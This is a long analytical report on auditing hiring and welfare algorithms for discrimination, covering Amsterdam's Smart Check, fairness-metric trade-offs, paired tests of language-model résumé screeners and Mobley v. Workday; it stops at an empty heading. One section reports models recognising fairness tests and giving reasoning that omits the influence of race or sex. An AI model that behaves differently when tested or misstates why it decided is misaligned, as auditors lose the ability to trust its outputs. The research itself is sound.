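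In Ricci, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because nearly all the promotions would have gone to white candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that discarding the results was itself race discrimination, because the city lacked "a strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that Ricci concerned identifiable people who had already studied for the exam and taken it. An employer that changes its algorithm for future applicants takes nothing away from them, because they had no right to the old version. Kim cites a 2013 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court found no discrimination against a Buffalo police officer who had the top score on an old promotion exam, which the city replaced partly to avoid lawsuits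 by minority officers.

Kim also doubts that designing a tool to be fair is enough, because an employer may discover only from the tool's results that the training data, such as supervisors' ratings, were biased against women.

Kim's reading of Ricci seems right, but it doesn't make every correction lawful. Rescoring people who have already applied would be closer to what New Haven did. Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex. It is safer to remove an input that widens the gap but does little to improve the prediction, and to do so before the next round of applications.

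Federal agencies have become more hostile to such corrections since Kim wrote. In June 2026 the Justice Department said that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC then rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by showing good-faith reliance on them, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains. Neither step overrules the court decisions that Kim relies on. But an employer that changes a tool after reviewing its results by race now has more reason to document why the new version is better at choosing employees.

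### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An auditor checking compliance with such a duty would examine what the company did, including which tests it ran and how it responded to the results. A company with an impact ratio of 0.7 could comply if it had investigated the gap and found no better alternative, while one that had never checked could be in breach even if its ratio was 1.

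This approach is better suited to problems that selection rates don't reveal. An impact ratio would have missed the harm from the hospital risk score, but a careful hospital might have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. But "reasonable" has no fixed meaning. Two auditors with the same data and formula should get the same impact ratio, but they could easily disagree about whether a company had been careful enough.

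Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI law on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), so that duty was never tested in practice. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. These start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes.

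## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, from fairness test to pilot

A company trying to meet Colorado's duty of care might have done much of what Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city left protected characteristics out of the inputs, measured the disparities that remained, corrected one of the largest and then ran a live pilot in 2023. Disparities reappeared in the pilot, in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the model. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Most of the test results come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the account of the city's decisions comes mainly from MIT Technology Review's article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside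 Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### The model and its labels

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems with a larger share of them and save €2.4 million a year.

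Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because an algorithm the national government used to look for childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input added to a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as possible proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

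The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". That label recorded the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted it was partly subjective. The target could therefore be biased, as with the hospital score that predicted cost. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, Smart Check would have learned to flag those applications more often.

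### The welfare recipients' objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. It first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 it called on the city to end the experiment. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input", which is true but doesn't convey its opposition.

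The council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure somewhat understates what the model was looking for, since it was also meant to catch honest mistakes. But the council was right that the rarity of fraud matters, because when few applications have anything wrong with them, even a fairly accurate model will flag mostly innocent people.

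Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting the model for nationality would not make it fair to subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in a particular postcode. Disparities between such small groups are also hard to detect. If an auditor divides 1,600 applicants into 24 subgroups, each has about 67 people, and the margin of error on a rate of 10% is about 7 percentage points.

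### Four measures of the first model

The city first ran the model in May 2022, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
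| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because the city can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. The third row, the false positive rate, also requires knowing which unflagged applications were in order.

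The false positive share made the disparity look smaller, though. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference was 70% among people whose applications did not warrant investigation. An applicant who has done nothing wrong would probably care more about the second figure.

All four rows are accurate only if staff judged the applications correctly. If one in ten of the flags counted as correct for non-Dutch applicants was a mistake, their false positive share would be 21.2% instead of 17.7%.

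Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Smart Check produced these disparities even though it did not use age or gender. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published the same month, describes the use of such sensitive information as a frequent cause of bias.

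European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so the city ran their tests itself and sent them the totals. Like Guidehouse in the Meta case, the journalists had to rely on counts from the organization being tested. They found no sign that the city had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Why the measures conflict

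Suppose a model screens 200 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A's applications contain errors, and a quarter of group B's do. These shares are called base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20/100 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
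| False positive rate | 20/100 = 20% | 10/150 = 6.7% |

In both groups, 20% of flags are wrong, so a flag means the same thing in each. This is calibration for a model that gives a yes or no instead of a score. Yet an applicant with a correct application is three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to group A's 20%, the model would have to flag 30 of group B's correct applications instead of 10, and then 43% of group B's flags would be wrong.

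The conflict follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate, w the share of flags that are wrong and c the share of errors caught, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × c

If w and c are the same for both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false accusations or catches no errors. Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A model can equalise w and the false positive rate by letting c vary, but few people would call it fair to catch, say, 30% of the errors in group A and 90% in group B.

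The Amsterdam figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the city could not have equalised every fairness measure at once. A regulator that tells providers to make error rates equal therefore has to specify which ones. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing one bias always increases another. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in both the first and third rows of the Amsterdam table, though it would have widened the gap in the last row.

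### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to correct the nationality gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled that way. The developers weight each of the 60 by 0.83 and each of the 40 by 1.25, so that both sets count as about 50 cases. Among applicants labelled not worthy, they weight the 40 with non-Western nationalities by 1.25 and the 60 with Western nationalities by 0.83. The investigation-worthy label is then equally common in both groups, so inputs that happen to distinguish the groups are less useful for predicting it. The model still doesn't use nationality, but the developers have to know it to set the weights.

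On the past applications, this nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong, as one would expect from the formula. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The city's team considered the result good enough to continue. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

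### What the pilot showed

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, but *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
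| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model, past applications | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men | Nearly equal |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. A provider that cannot say this could have trouble in court, because European rules of proof can require it to show that its system does not discriminate.

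De Koning's team wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. He later explained that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists as advantages that it treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

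### Why the test result did not carry over

The training cases came from applicants whom staff had already picked out for investigation. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 80% of problem applications and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 applications of which half have problems, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 20% of its flags are wrong. If only 7% have problems, the same model makes 56 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so 77% of its flags are wrong.

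This probably explains much of the excess flagging, which the city could have reduced by raising the threshold. It does not explain why the disparities reversed, and Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause. The new weights may have suited the applicants of 2021 and 2022 but overcorrected for those of 2023, if the inputs were related to nationality differently in 2023. Or staff may have judged flagged applications differently once the outcome mattered.

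Chance may also explain some of the reversal. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 points would be smaller than its margin of error of 3.1 points. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence of a bias against women than the figure of 22% suggests. Stopping was still reasonable, since the model had shown no benefit that could justify the risk.

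The city also lost its benchmark for comparing the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening. The register entry may reconcile the two accounts, since it describes an enforcement employee checking the applications that the model flagged. That check cannot show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

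### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act will make some of this testing compulsory for high-risk systems. Smart Check would very likely have qualified, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Under Article 10, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also address what the data are supposed to measure, which is worth examining for a label like "investigation worthy".

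Article 10 doesn't say which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards could specify both, and a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

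Checking for bias by ethnicity, religion or disability requires data that EU law generally forbids organisations to process. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a in July 2026 and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The processing must be strictly necessary. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep this limit. Organisations may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The extension permits these checks but does not require them. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list of sensitive data, so Amsterdam's main comparisons would not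 have needed this exception.

Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, which seems to rule out giving it to an outside auditor. The auditor could still have the provider run the tests, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 10, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exception for sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare.

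Amsterdam's work before the pilot would probably have satisfied much of Article 10, which concerns the data used to build and test a system. The problem appeared only with new applicants, so the Act's separate duty to monitor systems after release is better suited to finding it.

### Should the city have built it?

Amsterdam's defenders can point out that the safeguards worked. The city looked for bias, found it within a few months and stopped the pilot, whereas Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they automate a decision.

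This is a good argument for pilots but a weaker one for tests on past cases, which had wrongly reassured the city. The city could also have learned much the same thing at less risk to applicants. In 2022 investigators had rechecked flagged applications without consequences for applicants, and they could have done the same with 2023 applications flagged by the reweighted model, while caseworkers carried on as usual.

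De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city should not have built the model at all. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) warns of a high risk of discrimination wherever governments use algorithms to look for possible rule-breaking, including in social security. De Zwart would object even to an accurate model, because he doubts that judging people by data on past behaviour is legitimate. He suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Better procedures may not persuade the people affected. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly.

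The pilot partly supports the critics, since the city spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a model that was no better than its staff. It does not show that every such model would fail. Abandoning the model also did not make the screening fair, because applications went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

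## Paired tests of language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam compared groups of real applicants, who differed in much more than sex or nationality. A paired test avoids that problem because its two applications differ only in a signal such as the name. Employers increasingly use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, to sort résumés, and researchers now run paired tests on these models. Some tests have found bias in favour of White applicants, others have found bias in favour of Black applicants, and others have found no clear bias.

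### From newspaper adverts to prompts

The paired-test design comes from field studies of human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés, each randomly given a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Employers called back about 9.7% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, stronger résumés drew 30% more callbacks than weaker ones if they had White-sounding names, but not significantly more if they had Black-sounding names.

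An employer who receives the same résumé under two names may notice, so field studies mostly compare averages over many employers. A language model that starts fresh with each query has no memory of the earlier application, so an auditor can see its decision on the same résumé under both names.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran a paired test with the applications of 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges from the résumés and interview transcripts, then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. To check that the new names signaled race and sex, they had the models classify each applicant by both. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

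Eight models then scored every version from 1 to 5. They rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. Selection rates on the original applications had been much harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 gave its top score to Black applicants more often than to White ones, but White applicants passed more often if a score of 4 was enough to pass. Either difference could have come from the applicants' qualifications.

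### Separating a small effect from noise

A model may score the same application differently each time. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated scores had an average standard deviation of up to half a point on a ten-point scale.

Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers a model's scores by 0.1 points on average, and this effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 from one résumé to the next. Repeated scores of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.5. A single pair could easily show a gap of 0.8 points in either direction. If the auditor tests m résumés and submits each version r times, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about

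1.96 × √( (0.4² + 2 × 0.5²/r) / m )

The 2 is there because the scores of both versions vary.

| Test | Queries | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 résumé, each version once | 2 | 1.59 points |
| 1 résumé, each version 1,000 times | 2,000 | 0.79 points |
| 100 résumés, each version 10 times | 2,000 | 0.09 points |
| 1,000 résumés, each version once | 2,000 | 0.05 points |

Only the last test can comfortably detect a gap of 0.1 points. Submitting one résumé a thousand times shows very precisely how the model treats that résumé, but that résumé might be unusual. An auditor with 2,000 queries should therefore use them on new résumés.

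For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can count the pairs in which the answer changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. Both applicants got the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, the model called back only the applicant with the White name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times. Without a racial preference, each count would be about 698, give or take 37. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.3 points.

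Names can affect individual answers even when the average gap is zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even the most consistent of the 14 models in this study changed its answer in 547 pairs. Some of those answers would probably also change between two White names, so an auditor should include pairs of names from the same group as a baseline.

### Results that point in opposite directions

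GPT-3.5's gap is close to the human one. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a gap of 2.1 points from a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to large US employers. (Gao and colleagues use 1.6 points for the same experiment, a figure that adjusts for employer and occupation.)

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in 11.1%. These percentages measure how often the models showed bias, not how large it was. The results also depended on which names the researchers chose. In one set, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often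 in a large body of text as the Black male names. Matching the names by frequency in a different way could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests.

Most newer models show the opposite bias. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 they tested for sex bias favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later efforts to train models to behave well reversed the old bias. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 in the study, so the evidence for a reversal between generations is limited.

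Test results also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used short prompts that included instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. When they added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture, the gap in favour of Black candidates for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11, even with the same instructions against bias. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were responsible, but deleting them made little difference.

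*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that any racial gap in simple hiring decisions is now small. But the prompts were short and had no company details, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found.

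A model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended paying her less. An audit that covered only hiring would miss the disadvantage in pay.

Keita and colleagues also found a gap in estimated pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male versions also used more assertive words, such as "decisive" where the female version had "empathetic". To separate these effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and swapped the names and the descriptions independently. The name, title and pronouns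 had a detectable effect in only four of eight combinations, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptions explained the rest.

### A preference for machine-written résumés

An auditor working from a list of protected groups would test race, sex and perhaps age, but would have no reason to test whether it matters which program wrote the résumé. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new summary for the top of each résumé without changing the facts of the career. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

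The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries, even after the researchers adjusted for measurable features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. GPT-4o's adjusted preference was 82 percentage points, equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one 9%. Those adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to judge some of the pairs. The models tended to choose their own version even when people preferred the human-written one.

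Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in which a model chose four of ten résumés. Applicants who used the screening model to write their summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, than those who wrote their own.

The name "self-preference" is partly misleading, because a comparison with human writing can't show whether a model favours its own text or AI-written text in general. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, although DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries.

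Pagan and colleagues studied hiring when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored them. When the screening model was given only the letter, the most favoured model's letters gained 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. When it was also given the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some models still favoured their own letters, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

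The letters that did worst came from two small models that people can run free on a laptop. In the least favourable pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker candidates who had used a model whose letters scored higher. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more. The effect of the applicant's choice of model is much smaller than in the 2025 study, probably because the CV gave the screening models better evidence and no applicant wrote their own letter.

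No anti-discrimination law protects people who write their own résumés, but a preference for AI-written text could indirectly discriminate against older applicants if they use AI tools less. A paired test that changed only the applicant's age would miss this because the two résumés would otherwise have the same text. New York's compulsory audits would also miss it because they don't cover age.

Employers can reduce the preference by telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text, which cut GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 points. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut it to 30 points, though small models may be worse at judging résumés.

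There may be many more such preferences. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most of the tested models marked down candidates who expressed scepticism about AI, even when the candidates did so professionally. A paired test can measure a preference like this only after somebody has thought to look for it.

### What a name stands for

A name can signal class as well as race, and it can suggest age because first names go in and out of fashion. A model that gives a lower score to an applicant named Lakisha may be responding to the level of education or income associated with her name. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from names, but that finding may not hold for language models. An auditor can reduce the problem by using many names for each group and stating the same age in both versions of an application.

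Different signals of the same group may still give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Tonneau et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which the choice of signal changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias. A careful auditor would therefore report the effect of the particular names used and repeat the test with other signals. The distinction between race and class also matters legally, because marking someone down for seeming poor isn't direct race discrimination but may be indirect discrimination if it mostly affects Black applicants.

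Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a deeper objection to paired tests, which seem to assume that two people can be identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social position built up over centuries, and that it affects what the other facts about a person mean. On this view, the idea of changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same is incoherent.

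In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed applicants' names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. An auditor who wants to call this racial bias has to decide that the two degrees are equivalent, which is partly a judgement about fairness.

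*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two common replies. Greiner and Rubin argue that the experiment changes the decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components, some of which an experimenter can change separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

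The objection seems right about what "race" means, but it does little to weaken a test that finds a difference. If a model accepts a résumé under one name and rejects it under another, an employer will struggle to defend the difference whatever the name stands for. A test that finds no difference is much weaker evidence, because the model may still rely on proxies for race. Gaebler and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately even after they had removed names, pronouns and colleges.

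Access to a model's weights can help show what influences its decisions. Karvonen and Marks recorded the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while reading) of four open models on texts about Black and White people. They averaged the activations for each group and used the difference as a direction associated with race. For each new application, they shifted the activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages, and did the same for sex. This usually cut the gaps, including the one between universities, below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models were therefore probably responding to race, or something closely tied to it, and not just to the universities' prestige.

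### Test prompts and real products

The researchers wrote the prompts for these experiments. A commercial hiring product adds its own instructions, job details and cut-off score, and Karvonen and Marks showed that such details can create a large gap. Auditors can address this by running the same pairs through the product itself, but an outside auditor may need the provider's cooperation and would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the prompt or the model.

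Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which could affect their answers. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from different racial groups, then asked what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to testing.

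In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the models ranked four otherwise identical applicants equally. But the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and usually described that as a fairness test too. The ties may therefore mean only that the applications were otherwise identical.

One solution is to hide the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality but no single list looked like a test. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time and still showed no significant racial gap. With extra hiring data, the researchers could rule out an average penalty for Black names larger than about 0.05 places in a list of four, but they could not rule out penalties that small in lending or triage.

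The first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured racial effect, so an auditor who always lists the White name first could mistake an order effect for a racial one. Disguised lists also don't solve the problem of a provider that deliberately answers auditors differently from customers.

### Why the written reasons don't help much

A model's explanations can leave out the effect of race or sex on its decisions, so reading them can't replace running thousands of pairs, even though it would be less work. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. The model had written out its reasoning before each decision, and it never mentioned either characteristic. They also searched the explanations of three other models that showed bias and found no mention of race or sex.

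Most résumés contain grounds for either accepting or rejecting the applicant. Six years of experience, for example, can be a solid record or slightly too little for a senior post. If a model accepts an applicant under one name and rejects the same applicant under another, its explanation can describe the experience as solid in the first case and slightly too little in the second. Both explanations sound reasonable and could be true.

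In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, the racial gap disappeared when models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning evidently had some effect on the decisions, but it didn't reveal the influence of race. A rejected applicant who receives such an explanation has less information than the researchers, because the applicant never sees what the model would have written for the same application under another name.

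## Mobley v. Workday and the proof of disparate impact in a US court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used recruiting software from Workday, a Californian company, and every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. He had only his rejections as evidence, whereas researchers can test a language model by sending it the same résumé under two names. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, has since ruled on who can be liable and which laws apply, but not yet on whether the software disadvantages anyone.

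### Suing the company that sells the software

Mobley first went to the EEOC, which dismissed his charge in November 2022 after 17 months, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Judge Lin then dismissed his first complaint in court because he had called Workday an employment agency without plausibly alleging that it helped employers find staff, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). She let him amend the complaint to argue that Workday was the employers' agent.

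The new complaint described a typical application. Mobley would click on a job advert, reach a Workday page on the employer's website and upload his résumé, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. The degree made his race and approximate age easy to guess. Some employers required a Workday-branded personality test, which Mobley alleged would screen out people with depression. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

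Workday argued that federal employment law covers employers, not their software suppliers. Judge Lin disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Lin reasoned that the statutes also cover an employer's agents, and that employers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, to Workday. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

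At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin's reading also puts the duty on the company best able to check the model, since employers often know little about how it works.

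Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended this outcome. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a tool harms a group is not enough to show intent. Mobley may revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent, which would probably have to come from internal documents.

### What a hundred rejections show

Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed. At this stage a plaintiff only has to make a claim plausible, and Lin thought the number of rejections, their timing and the range of employers were enough to do that.

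The rejections are weaker as statistical evidence. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. The plaintiffs took these figures from a Workday witness's testimony, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. If each application independently had a 7.6% chance of an offer, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if Mobley chose popular jobs where the chance was only 2%, 13% of applicants for such jobs would be rejected that many times in a row.

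Neither calculation includes anyone younger than Mobley or of a different race. His run of rejections, however unlikely, cannot show a difference between groups without data on how other applicants fared.

### From one applicant to millions

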